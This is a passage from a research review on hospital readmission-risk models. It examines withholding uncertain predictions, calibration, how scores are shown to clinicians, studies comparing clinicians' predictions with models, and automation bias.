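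They also explained when this happens. If the model's confidence in the right answer follows a symmetrical bell curve within a group, withholding uncertain cases raises accuracy when the model was already right more than half the time, and lowers it otherwise. The 1,000 discharges are an extreme example. Before the hospital withholds any scores, the model is wrong about 96 percent of the patients who return. Once the hospital withholds the uncertain scores, the model is wrong about all the returning patients whose scores are still shown.

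The same paper offered a partial remedy, which was to train models to do well on their worst group. Accuracy was then similar across groups from the start, and withholding predictions helped the groups more evenly. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (Shah, Bu and colleagues, 2022) shows that withholding predictions can also widen gaps between groups when a model predicts a quantity instead of a category. It proves that every group benefits if the model's estimates and its uncertainty are both well calibrated within each group. That condition is hard to meet for readmission because some of the models are so unevenly calibrated.

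*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) examines a related problem in intensive care patients from Boston. The models identified 25 medical conditions, so the paper compares diagnoses, not demographic groups.

| Model | AUC, all predictions | AUC averaged over levels of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Health records only | 0.681 | 0.625 |
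| Records and chest X-rays | 0.739 | 0.705 |
| Records and X-rays, extra weight for rare conditions | 0.742 | 0.764 |

Withholding uncertain predictions made the first two models worse on average. Lechuga López and colleagues attribute this to poor calibration, especially for rare conditions, where the models were often confident when wrong. Poor calibration is probably only part of the explanation, because the patients who remain after uncertain cases are removed have more similar risks, and that alone lowers the AUC. In the readmission example, the AUC falls from 0.70 to about 0.645 among patients whose scores the hospital still shows. Training still seems to matter, because the same kind of selection raised average performance when rare conditions were weighted in training.

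Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, shows that calibrating a model's probabilities can't by itself correct a wrong ranking of cases by uncertainty. If a model is more confident in its errors than in its correct predictions, adjusting its confidence uniformly leaves the same errors above the cut-off.

### What the clinician sees

*Second Opinion Needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) argues that a medical model should be able to abstain with an "I don't know" so that a human takes another look. *Clinical AI Tools Must Convey Predictive Uncertainty for Each Individual Patient* (Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2023) recommends conformal prediction for showing each patient's uncertainty. Both papers are right that clinicians can't judge from a model's average accuracy how far to trust one prediction. For readmission, though, "I don't know" would often mean only that the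 patient's risk is moderate, which a score of 25 percent already shows.

The form of the message matters for the woman visiting Ohio. Suppose her score is 14 percent because of the false zero. If the software hides the score, the nurse also loses the part of the estimate that was correctly based on her age and blood results. A general warning that the score "may be unreliable" doesn't tell the nurse whether the true risk is higher or lower. A range can be falsely reassuring, because several models that all use the same false zero might give scores between 12 and 16 percent.

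Giving the nurse a reason would help her most. If the screen shows "no earlier admissions recorded; lives outside Ohio", she can ask about other hospitals, learn of the four admissions and correct the record. A simple check of the patient's address could trigger this message without a measure of uncertainty. For the young man with the heart defect, the reason would be that the training data had few similar patients. The nurse can't correct that, but she would know to rely more on his cardiologist.

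*Lessons learned from the hospital to home community care program in Singapore* reports that clinicians in a readmission programme wanted to know why the software had labelled a patient high risk, and preferred one combined score to several. This gives some support for including reasons with a warning that a score may be unreliable, although the clinicians were talking about high-risk alerts. Their preference for a single score is still a reason to avoid showing a second number for uncertainty beside the first.

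Developers can also express certainty in words. *Psychosis Prognosis Predictor* sorts predictions of recovery into categories graded by certainty, including "unsure". Accuracy rose as the researchers excluded the less certain categories, but fewer patients then had a usable prediction. The researchers calculated this from patient data and did not test how clinicians respond to the words.

The best user test suggests that withholding a prediction itself influences clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 259 clinicians in nine American states to treat patients described in short case reports. Each patient had acute respiratory failure caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. The clinicians first judged three cases without the model. For the next six, a random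 group saw every prediction, while the others saw "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The table covers the medical conditions for which the model's prediction was wrong or, in a small share of cases, correct but withheld.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
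| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed nearly all the extra unneeded treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such software in practice and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

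Real software would probably do worse, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide what to withhold. About 89 percent of the withheld predictions were wrong, a far higher share than any detector could achieve for rare unusual patients. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison with them.

The result only partly applies to readmission. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study still saw predictions for the other conditions, which may have drawn attention away from the missing one, while a readmission model gives a single score. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) is closer to the readmission case because participants in its wildlife conservation task saw either the whole prediction or none. Jabbour and colleagues report that deferral reduced the harm from wrong predictions in that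 study. Neither study tested a warning that gave a reason, and no user test seems to have compared the different displays for readmission.

### Patients left without a score

Patients without a score can miss out on support without anyone noticing. If a hospital offers home visits only to patients who score 40 or more, its software will probably treat a missing score like one below the threshold. In the example with 1,000 discharges, that would exclude 209 patients, including 70 of the 170 who return.

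*Two Machine Learning Models to Economize Glaucoma Screening Programs* leaves many doubtful cases without a prediction and recommends that these people still join the screening programme. An eye screening programme may have room for them, but a hospital with about 50 places for home visits can't give one to each of 209 unscored patients. A nurse who spent ten minutes reviewing each patient would need about 35 hours, and the withheld score would often be the best guide to whom to review first.

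Withholding scores can also be abused. Rabanser shows that a model's owner can deny chosen people a service by making the model look uncertain about them, while its overall accuracy stays high. A hospital could produce the same effect by accident if its software lacks data on one group and nobody counts how many people in that group go without a score.

For most patients, the hospital should show the score and add any specific reason to doubt it. Withholding the score makes more sense for patients whom the developers excluded from their data, such as the woman going home with high blood pressure after a caesarean, because no test has shown that the scores are accurate for such patients. She still needs a way into the programme, and referral by a clinician, which Cleveland Clinic allows whatever the score, works only if someone notices that she might need help.

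## Do clinicians predict readmission better than the model, and for which patients?

On average, clinicians do not predict readmission better than a model. Clinicians who have cared for the patient rank risk about as well as an ordinary model, while those who see only the chart do worse than the stronger models. But clinicians and models make different mistakes, and in the largest bedside study, combining their predictions ranked patients better than using either alone. None of the researchers designed their comparison to test unusual patients, so the evidence about which patients clinicians judge better than models is indirect.

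### Two small studies on the wards

An early study, published in 2011 and summarised in *Man vs. Machine* (Nguyen, Washington and colleagues, 2021), compared predictions by doctors, nurses and case managers with those of a standard risk tool for 159 patients over 65. The three groups had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.59, and the tool had 0.56, so none did much better than guessing. With so few patients, each AUC is uncertain by about 0.10 in either direction, and the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either the staff or the tool.

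*Clinicians can independently predict 30-day hospital readmissions* (2018) describes a larger study of 359 patients discharged from general medicine at an academic referral hospital, of whom 78 (22 percent) were readmitted. Attending physicians (the senior doctors in charge), residents (doctors in specialist training) and nurses estimated each patient's percentage chance of readmission, and the researchers compared these estimates with LACE.

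| Predictor | AUC | 95 percent interval | Average estimate for patients who returned | Average estimate for the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attending physicians | 0.689 | 0.603–0.776 | 48% | 31% |
| Residents | 0.641 | 0.543–0.739 | 46% | 35% |
| Nurses | 0.628 | 0.540–0.716 | 40% | 31% |
| LACE | 0.620 | 0.521–0.718 | – | – |

The attending physicians' lead over LACE could be due to chance. All three groups also overestimated readmissions, with average estimates of 32 to 37 percent compared with an actual rate of 22 percent. A clinician can therefore have a fair idea of which patients are at higher risk and still estimate their probability of readmission poorly.

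The researchers also tested whether LACE added anything to clinicians' own predictions. With the clinician's estimate held fixed, each extra LACE point multiplied the odds of readmission by 1.10 when the estimate came from a resident, 1.10 when it came from a nurse and 1.08 when it came from an attending physician. Only the residents' result was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that LACE helped only with residents' predictions. They suggested that such tools may be most useful to inexperienced staff. The data don't support that distinction, because the three effects are almost the same size and a third of the nurses' estimates were missing.

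LACE is a fairly weak model to compare clinicians against, though many newer models are hardly better. In *Performance of Machine Learning Models in Predicting 30-Day General Medicine Readmissions*, a 2025 Australian study, regression models predicted readmission only marginally better than LACE.

### The Parkland study

Nguyen and colleagues ran a much larger comparison at Parkland Hospital in Dallas, a public hospital where about half the patients in the study relied on charity care or had no ordinary insurance. In the autumn of 2017, the team questioned 106 clinicians on the wards, nearly all of them doctors, about patients due to leave that day. Without seeing the model's score, the clinicians rated each patient's risk of readmission and their own confidence from 1 to 5. They also chose the most likely reason for a return: a medical problem, a social problem, or mental health or substance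 use.

The study covered 1,183 hospital stays, of which 246 (20.8 percent) were followed by a readmission. The team checked for readmissions at 80 hospitals within 100 miles, whereas the 2018 study could miss patients who went elsewhere. Some of the researchers had earlier developed the model, which used 24 items from the electronic record. The team counted a clinician's rating of 4 or 5 as high risk, as well as a model score in the top two fifths of the range from the model's original validation study.

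They then fitted a logistic regression that combined the model's score with the clinician's rating. The table compares the performance of the score, the rating and the regression. The shares in the last two rows follow from the published sensitivities and specificities.

| | Clinicians | Model | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Sensitivity | 43.9% | 75.2% | 65.5% |
| Specificity | 79.0% | 48.9% | 66.7% |
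| Share of patients labelled high risk | 26% | 56% | 40% |
| Share of labelled patients who returned | 35% | 28% | 34% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model was better at predicting who would return and clinicians at predicting who would not. Most of that difference comes from the thresholds the researchers chose, which labelled more than twice as many patients high risk on the model's scores as on the clinicians' ratings. With a stricter threshold, the model would have performed much like the clinicians. If the scores of patients who returned and those who did not follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.66 and a specificity of 79 percent has a sensitivity of about 41 percent, compared with 44 percent for the clinicians, whose figure has a margin of error of about six points.

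The paper's claim that clinicians underestimated risk has a similar weakness. A rating of 3 out of 5 does not correspond to any percentage, and the clinicians rated more patients as high risk (26 percent) than actually returned (21 percent).

The four-point gain from combining the two is better evidence that clinicians' predictions contain different information from the model's, and it is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers seem to have fitted and tested the combination on the same patients, which usually inflates results, but a formula with two inputs can't overfit much when it is fitted to data with 246 returns to the hospital.

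The paper's sensitivities and specificities show that the combination caught about 10 percentage points fewer of the returns than the model did, but correctly identified about 18 points more of the patients who would not return. The paper's text reports the opposite, saying that the combination caught 21.5 points more of the returns than the model and was 12.3 points worse at recognising patients who would not return. Those figures match a comparison with the clinicians, not the model. At these thresholds, a hospital that already used the model would mainly have fewer false alarms if it added its doctors' ratings.

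### When the doctor and the model disagreed

Clinicians and the model gave the same label to only 56.7 percent of patients. Some of that agreement is luck, which the kappa statistic removes:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. At Parkland it was 0.16, which implies chance alone would have produced agreement on about 48 percent of patients. So the two predictors identified largely different patients, even though they had the same AUC.

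Of all returns, 40.7 percent were predicted by the model but not by clinicians, and 9.3 percent were predicted by clinicians but not by the model. Combining these figures with the overall agreement gives an approximate count of patients in each group.

| Clinician's label | Model's label | Patients | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 228 | 85 (37%) |
| High | Low | 76 | 23 (30%) |
| Low | High | 435 | 100 (23%) |
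| Low | Low | 443 | 38 (9%) |

The published figures aren't fully consistent, so these percentages could be off by several points, but the pattern is clear. Among patients the model labelled low risk, those the clinician was worried about returned to the hospital about three times as often as the rest, so clinicians had noticed something the label did not reflect.

Clinicians' low-risk ratings were less useful than their high-risk ratings. When the model rated a patient high risk and the clinician disagreed, the patient returned 23 percent of the time, slightly more often than the average patient at Parkland. The rate was 37 percent when both rated the patient high risk, so the clinician's low rating was informative, but it indicated only about average risk. The model alone rated nearly six times as many patients high risk as the clinician alone did.

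Clinicians' confidence did not predict when they would beat the model. When they were confident, they and the model both had an AUC of 0.70. When they were not, their AUC was 0.59 and the model's was 0.62, a difference that could be due to chance. The patients clinicians found hard to judge were mostly hard for the model too. A hospital could still use clinicians' confidence to decide how far to trust either estimate, since combining the two gave an AUC of 0.74 when clinicians were confident and 0.65 when they were not.

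### Readmissions with a social cause

Many people expect clinicians to predict readmission better than the model when the risk comes from something outside the medical record, such as a patient having nowhere to live or nobody to help at home. Nguyen and colleagues expected this too, and gave it as their reason for thinking doctors would outperform the model overall.

They tested their hypothesis on the 296 patients for whom the clinician named a social problem, mental health or substance use as the most likely reason for readmission, and the result contradicted it. The model ranked these patients by risk slightly better than the clinicians, and its sensitivity and specificity were also slightly better. Combining the two again worked best, with an AUC of 0.74 (interval 0.68 to 0.79).

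Nguyen and colleagues suggest that medical training gives doctors little practice in weighing social risks, and that doctors may be too optimistic about their own patients. Another possible reason is that the patient's record already reflects some social risks. The model's inputs included past emergency visits, past admissions and type of insurance. Someone who has been homeless for a year may well have all three on record, so knowing that the patient is homeless may improve a doctor's prediction less than she expects.

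The test has limits for patients like the widower whose wife used to sort his tablets, because the clinicians named only a category of reason. A doctor who chose "social problem" might have learned something decisive that morning, or might only have known that the patient was poor, as many patients at Parkland were. Patients with a decisive fact missing from their records were probably a small part of the 296, so we can infer little about them from the group average. The survey also left out nurses, social workers and case managers, who may be more likely than a doctor to hear about a death in the family.

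So the study is good evidence against a general rule that doctors know best when the problem is social, but weak evidence about what to do when a clinician can name a specific fact the model lacks. Combining the clinicians' predictions with the model's gave strong results, which suggests that clinicians contributed something in these cases even though their own ranking was no better than the model's.

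### Transplant patients at the Mayo Clinic

In *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, Orfanoudaki, Saghafian and colleagues trained a model on 1,537 kidney, liver and heart transplants at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona. Within 30 days, 23 percent of the patients were readmitted. The model's AUC was 0.840 overall, but 0.975 for livers, 0.770 for kidneys and 0.668 for hearts. The researchers attribute the low figure for hearts to the small number of heart recipients, only 136.

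The liver result is far above those of other readmission models, possibly because the model used information that was not yet available at discharge. One of its ten most important inputs for liver patients was whether the new organ was working, which came from a transplant registry. The paper does not give the date when the registry recorded this.

For the comparison, 38 specialists in transplantation or endocrinology (the treatment of hormone disorders, including diabetes) reviewed up to five cases each on a website, producing 125 evaluations of 83 patients. For each case, they read the patient's data, estimated the risk in steps of ten percentage points, then saw the model's prediction and estimated again. Their first estimates had an AUC of 0.550, compared with 0.886 for the model on the same cases.

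The researchers measured how far each expert moved towards the model with a quantity called the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

An expert who first estimates 25 percent, sees the model's prediction of 65 percent and settles on 45 percent has moved halfway to the prediction, giving it a weight of 50 percent. The weight is 0 percent if the expert ignores the model and 100 percent if the expert adopts its prediction.

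| Experts | Evaluations | Model's AUC | Experts' AUC before advice | Experts' AUC after advice | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 125 | 0.886 | 0.550 | 0.612 | 36% |
| Transplantation | 47 | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.877 | 54% |
| Endocrinology | 78 | 0.937 | 0.509 | 0.522 | 26% |
| Doctors | 75 | 0.882 | 0.593 | 0.644 | 43% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 50 | 0.905 | 0.483 | 0.565 | 26% |

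Orfanoudaki and colleagues attribute the low weight experts gave the model to algorithm aversion. That explanation seems fair for these cases, since the website showed the experts how accurate the model was and their own first estimates were close to guesses. Years of experience made little difference to the weight they gave it.

After transplant specialists saw the model's advice, their AUC was higher than the model's on the same cases, which would mean that they knew when to follow the advice and when not to. But this is the least reliable result in the table. If their cases included the usual share of readmissions, only about nine of the 47 evaluations concerned a patient who came back, and an AUC based on so few readmissions can easily be off by 20 points. Researchers should repeat this part of the study with several hundred cases.

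The survey's design made it hard for the experts to do well. They never met the patients, so they could not use what they would normally learn from talking to them or watching them try to stand. The researchers chose this deliberately, to give the experts and the model the same information, and they acknowledge that real decisions draw on more. But the information may not have been quite the same. The paper's example screen, for a liver patient, omits the length of stay and whether the new organ was working, both of which were among the model's most important inputs for livers.

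The Mayo study therefore measures how well specialists turn a page of numbers into a probability. They did this poorly, partly because they relied on average blood sugar and a history of diabetes, while the model relied more on the patient's lowest and highest blood sugar. The study doesn't show how well the same specialists would predict readmission for their own patients.

### Do experts see risks that the model misses?

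Orfanoudaki and colleagues argue that the experts sometimes outperformed the model. They count as examples the third of evaluations of patients who returned in which experts still rated the risk higher than the model did after seeing the advice. This table converts the published percentages into counts of evaluations for the experts' first estimates, made before they saw any advice.

| | Expert above model | Same | Expert below model | Total |
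|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient returned | 7 (29%) | 1 (4%) | 16 (67%) | 24 |
| Patient did not return | 63 (62%) | 15 (15%) | 23 (23%) | 101 |

Experts gave a higher estimate than the model less than half as often for patients who returned as for those who did not, the opposite of what we would expect if higher estimates reflected insight. Of the 70 evaluations in which the expert saw more risk than the model, only seven concerned a patient who came back and 63 were false alarms, so the seven alone are not evidence of insight.

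The experts may still have had some insight, because the pattern in the table would appear whether they knew nothing or a little. An expert who knew nothing and gave every patient a 25 percent chance of readmission would be below the model for most patients who returned and above it for most who didn't, simply because the model gave the first group higher scores.

A proper test would take patients with the same model score and check whether those whom experts rated as higher risk returned more often. The Parkland counts come close, because they compare patients the model labeled the same, and the clinicians' ratings did add information there. The Parkland result may differ because the doctors had met their patients, or because the model was weaker and left more for them to add.

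### The "centaur" model

The Mayo team also built a model they call a centaur, after a form of chess in which a person and a computer play as a team. Despite the name, no doctor takes part once the model is built.

The researchers first fitted a simple formula to the experts' estimates, to predict what an expert would say about any patient:

expert's estimate ≈ −0.50 + 0.0023 × age + 0.0081 × body mass index + 0.0033 × creatinine + 0.0015 × average blood sugar on the last day + 0.016 (if diabetic) + 0.025 × HbA1c

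HbA1c is a blood test that reflects sugar levels over the past few months. For a 56-year-old without diabetes who has a body mass index of 28, a creatinine of 2.2, an average blood sugar of 143 and an HbA1c of 5.7, the formula gives about 22 percent. The team added this number for every patient to the model's inputs and retrained it, and the AUC rose from 0.840 to 0.864.

Every item in the formula was already in the record, so the imitation expert added no unrecorded facts about a patient. It did supply a ready-made way of combining six inputs, which is a sensible use of expert opinion and may help when a flexible method has little more than a thousand patients to learn from.

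The gain is also uncertain. Each test set had about 384 patients and 88 returns, so either AUC could be off by about 0.05, though the comparison is somewhat more reliable because both versions were tested on the same patients. AUC rose by a similar amount, from 0.816 to 0.836, on test patients who were not in the survey. The Parkland combination is closer to a real partnership between clinician and model because one of its two inputs came from a clinician who knew the patient.

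### Doctors who read notes and case descriptions

In the NYUTron paper, Jiang and colleagues asked six doctors to read 20 discharge summaries and predict whether each patient would be readmitted. Eleven of the patients were. The model correctly predicted nine of the eleven readmissions, while the median for the doctors was half. The typical doctor and the model each wrongly predicted readmission for one of the other nine patients.

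That is a difference of three or four patients. Because only eleven patients were readmitted, the model's true sensitivity could be from about 48 to 98 percent. The notes came from across the health system, but five of the six doctors were neurosurgeons or neurosurgery trainees, and the other was an intensive care resident. More than half of the patients in the sample were readmitted, compared with about one in nine in the model's live trial, so a doctor who expected the usual rate would predict too few readmissions. Twenty cases can support little more than Jiang and colleagues' claim that NYUTron was competitive with a small group of physicians.

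*From Clinical Judgment to Large Language Models* (2025) used 404 cases to compare predictions of emergency visits as well as unplanned admissions within 30 days. GPT-5 turned each patient's coded data into a short case description, which 35 physicians and eight language models read. A model trained on the coded data had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the best language models and 0.65 for the physicians together. Stronger language models are now available, so the gap between language models and physicians may be wider.

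Individual physicians' AUCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.83, and three of the 35 beat the trained model. Those three would have to repeat their success on new patients before a hospital could rely on their predictions, because in a group of 35, a few will score well by luck unless each judges a very large number of cases. At Parkland, clinicians ranked patients better when they felt confident, but in this study the physicians' confidence had almost no correlation with whether they were right (0.07), and the trained model's confidence had only a weak correlation with whether it was right (0.21).

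*Predicting 30-Day Mortality and Readmission Using Hospital Discharge Summaries*, also from 2025, compared the same three kinds of predictor on the Boston records. Trained models again beat both physicians and general language models, but none of the three reached the researchers' standard for clinical use, a Matthews correlation coefficient above 0.8. This coefficient measures the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The Parkland figures work out to about 0.21 for the clinicians, 0.20 for the model and 0.27 for the two combined, all far below that standard.

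Expertise may not improve predictions in some fields. *Hard for humans, hard for machines* (Boag, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2021) compared models with experts and non-experts at predicting readmission after a psychiatric stay. HealthExec, apparently describing this study, reports that the non-clinicians clearly outperformed the clinicians, and that feedback improved the non-clinicians' predictions but not the clinicians'. The study predicted readmission within 180 days, so its results apply only loosely here.

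### Bedside knowledge and stronger models

Clinicians predicted readmission about as well as the model in studies where they had cared for the patient, and worse than the model in studies where they had only read about the patient. The AUCs suggest that something other than meeting the patient may explain this difference.

| Study | What the clinicians had | Clinicians' AUC | Model's or tool's AUC |
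|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 study | Own patients | 0.50–0.59 | 0.56 |
| *Clinicians can independently predict 30-day hospital readmissions* | Own patients | 0.63–0.69 | 0.62 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Own patients | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Orfanoudaki and colleagues | Data on a screen | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| *From Clinical Judgment to Large Language Models* | Written case descriptions | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The clinicians' results overlap between the two kinds of study. The doctors who read case descriptions did about as well as the doctors at Parkland. The models' results differed more, with AUCs of at most 0.66 in the bedside studies and at least 0.79 in the studies that used case descriptions. Different patients and outcomes explain some of this, so comparing the columns gives only a rough guide.

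None of these studies compared clinicians who knew their patients with a model as strong as NYUTron or Comet. Such a model would probably rank patients better than the clinicians would. It is harder to guess whether adding the clinicians' ratings would still improve the model's predictions. Doctors and nurses have less to add to a model that uses clinical notes, because the notes already contain some of what they know.

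### Unusual patients in these studies

Even the Parkland study was far too small to test rare kinds of patients. If congenital anomalies were as common there as at Cleveland Clinic, it included about six patients with them, perhaps one of whom was readmitted. Transplant patients are unusual for a general readmission model, but the Mayo team built its model specifically for them. Heart patients came closest to being a poorly represented group in the Mayo study, but the paper reports the experts' accuracy by specialty, not by organ.

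The 2018 study comes closest to answering the question, because the clinicians marked which patients had certain characteristics and the researchers calculated a separate AUC for each group.

| Patients whom the clinician marked as having | Attending physicians | Residents | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| An organ transplant | 0.66 (49 patients) | 0.49 (48) | 0.57 (30) |
| Poor social support | 0.63 (52) | 0.67 (53) | 0.59 (24) |
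| Poor understanding of their illness | 0.71 (88) | 0.52 (79) | 0.78 (44) |
| Poor adherence to treatment | 0.61 (68) | 0.70 (52) | 0.50 (40) |

The nurses' 0.78 for patients with a poor understanding of their illness is the highest of 24 such figures in the paper, and its interval runs from 0.61 to 0.94, so it is probably partly due to luck. An advantage for nurses is plausible here, since they may spend more time than doctors explaining medicines and hearing what patients make of them. But the same nurses did no better than chance with patients who didn't follow their treatment, where one might expect a similar advantage.

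The groups also differ from column to column because each clinician decided whom to mark. The paper gives no AUC for LACE within these groups, so even if the nurses' AUC of 0.78 were reliable, it would not show that they predicted readmission better than LACE for these patients.

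## How do clinicians respond to a score that is right or wrong?

Clinicians get no benefit from a good readmission score if they ignore it, and a bad score can lead them to a worse decision than they would have made alone. Experiments on diagnosis have repeatedly shown that bad advice does harm. There is less direct evidence on readmission, and it points more towards clinicians neglecting the score than being misled by it. Staff tend to move their estimates only part of the way towards the score, and at one large hospital many no longer know it exists.

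### Telling automation bias from algorithm aversion

Automation bias means following a system's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have led to a different decision. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, traces the idea to research on aviation. Algorithm aversion means giving a model's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. Both can happen on the same ward. A resident might skip the follow-up call for the woman visiting Ohio because her score is low, even though she has told him about her other hospital stays this year. His colleague might dismiss another patient's well-founded score of 45 because that patient looks well.

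Researchers can't identify either error from the final decision alone, because the resident might have skipped the call anyway. In an experiment, they can tell the two errors apart by recording the clinician's judgement first and then showing advice they know to be right or wrong.

| First judgement | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | No conflict | Switching suggests automation bias |
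| Wrong | Not switching suggests algorithm aversion | Tests neither |

A single case in which a clinician switches to the tool's answer proves little, because following a tool that is usually more accurate than she is may be sensible even though it will sometimes lead her to a wrong answer. Researchers therefore compare rates over many cases and ask whether the clinician had evidence that should have stopped her from switching.

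How clinicians respond to wrong scores is harder to test for readmission than for diagnosis, because a patient can be readmitted even if a predicted risk of 20 percent was correct. To create a clearly wrong score, researchers would have to corrupt it, for example by removing a patient's past admissions from the model's input while leaving them in the chart the clinician reads.

### Experiments on readmission and discharge

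Nurses at OSF HealthCare, a Catholic health system based in Illinois, used to assess readmission risk with a checklist. OSF's *30-Day Readmissions* puts the cost of that nursing time at more than $3 million a year and reports that the checklist's false positives created a lot of unnecessary work. Schreiner, Thurston and Willemsen-Dunlap (2020), in *Readmission Risk Assessment Technologies and the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, studied how OSF case managers used a tool that estimates risk from 50 facts about the patient. They surveyed 56 case managers, in a control group and an experimental group, about fictional patients. They expected to see anchoring, the habit of starting from whatever number is at hand and adjusting it.

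The case managers moved their estimates towards the tool's number, then adjusted them using their own expertise. They adjusted them again when they learned what other human experts thought. The paper's abstract gives the direction of these shifts but not their size. Even a large shift would not demonstrate automation bias, because the patients were fictional and there were no real outcomes to show whose estimate was better. Moving towards a tool that contains real information is sensible. The specialists in the Mayo Clinic survey moved only a little over a third of the way, which was too little.

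Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues, in *Higher Quality and Lower Cost from Improving Hospital Discharge Decision Making*, tested a readmission estimate for a different purpose, deciding when a surgical patient should go home. Twenty resident physicians and 105 fourth-year medical students made discharge decisions for 30 patients using copies of real records. The tool estimated each patient's chance of readmission if discharged that day, with an 80 percent confidence interval, and compared it with a target rate for the type of operation. It recommended discharge once the whole interval was below the target and recommended against it while the estimate was above the target. In between, it left the decision to the physician. Participants earned $5 for each patient they discharged who was not readmitted.

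One group had only the records, and another also saw the tool's estimates and recommendations. For a third group, the recommendation was the default, and anyone who rejected it had to enter reasons.

| | Records only | Recommendation shown | Recommendation as default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 43 | 42 | 40 |
| Average stay before any readmission | 7.8 days | 7.2 days | 6.7 days |
| Readmitted, all patients | 10.2% | 10.4% | 9.8% |
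| Readmitted, high-risk operations | 13.5% | 12.7% | 10.8% |

Showing the recommendation without making it the default had no statistically significant effect on length of stay or readmissions. Making it the default shortened stays by almost a day and, after adjustment for other factors, cut readmissions after high-risk operations by 4.5 percentage points. Fewer than half of the 82 people who used the tool rated both its estimates and its confidence intervals at least 3 out of 5 for usefulness. Those who did discharged their patients about half a day sooner.

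This looks like algorithm aversion that changing the default partly overcame. But the experiment used the same statistical model to produce the recommendations and to determine which patients came back. The advice therefore could not be systematically wrong, and people who followed it were bound to do well on average. Cox and colleagues say they were testing whether people would use the tool's information. Their experiment can't show how the default would affect patients for whom the model is wrong.

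Cox, Leeds and colleagues (2021) ran a more realistic follow-up, *Effects of patients' hospital discharge preferences on uptake of clinical decision support*, in which 38 medical students examined eight trained actors playing surgical patients, some with the tool and some without. Each actor followed a script and was either eager or reluctant to go home. When the tool recommended discharge, students followed that advice about 20 percent more often if the patient was eager.

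The researchers compared these decisions with those from an earlier experiment that had no actors. A patient's eagerness to leave raised the odds of discharge by 75 percent without the tool but made almost no difference with it. Reluctance lowered the odds by 40 percent without the tool and by 67 percent with it. The tool seems to have helped students resist pressure to send someone home early, but not pressure to keep someone in.

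The paper concludes that the students neither ignored the tool nor relied on it too much, but the design supports only part of that conclusion. The computer again drew readmissions from the model's own estimates, so a patient's reluctance to go home did not affect whether she would return. A student who kept her in for that reason departed from the advice without gaining any accuracy. On a real ward, reluctance might be a useful warning, for example if the patient knows that she has nobody to help her at home. Four of the researchers are also named as inventors on a patent for this kind of system.

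### Wrong advice in diagnosis

The strongest evidence on how clinicians respond to wrong advice comes from diagnosis, where researchers know the right answer and can plant errors. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) gave case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure to hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two cases unaided, then six with a model's predictions. According to The Hospitalist, 231 clinicians saw only the predictions and 226 also saw explanations based on the chest X-ray. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from one the researchers had deliberately biased.

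Clinicians were right 73 percent of the time without a model. The table shows their accuracy with one, as reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Without explanations, the standard model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 points, while the biased model lowered it by 11.3. At those rates, showing predictions would lower accuracy overall if more than about one in five cases got a biased prediction. With explanations, the threshold would be about one in three, although the small improvement in accuracy that explanations made when predictions were biased could be due to chance.

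A knee-scan experiment in China shows more because each clinician read the same scans with and without the software's diagnosis. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn anterior cruciate ligament, one of the main ligaments of the knee, in 200 cases. Half of them started with the software and half without it, and they swapped after a two-week break. The clinicians saw the software's confidence level for each diagnosis and had been told not to rely on it completely. The published proportions for each combination of answers give the following rates.

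| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all readings | 91% | 9% |
| Clinicians correct without software | 88% | 77% |
| Clinicians correct with software | 99% | 67% |

Clinicians' overall accuracy rose from 87.2 percent alone to 96.4 percent with the software, which was also higher than the software's accuracy alone, so they must have rejected many of its errors. They showed almost no algorithm aversion. When the software was right about a case that a clinician had gotten wrong alone, the clinician got it right with the software's help 97 percent of the time.

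Clinicians also showed automation bias. When the software was wrong, clinicians who had been right on their own switched to a wrong answer about 24 percent of the time. These readings made up 45.5 percent of the remaining errors. The 24 percent is probably an overestimate of the software's effect, since people also change their answers between sittings for no good reason. Of the readings where both the clinician and the software had been wrong, 38 percent became right in the assisted round, even though the advice could hardly have helped. The fall from 77 to 67 percent is a fairer measure of the harm, though it is based on only about 18 scans. None of the clinicians interviewed afterwards thought the software had misled them.

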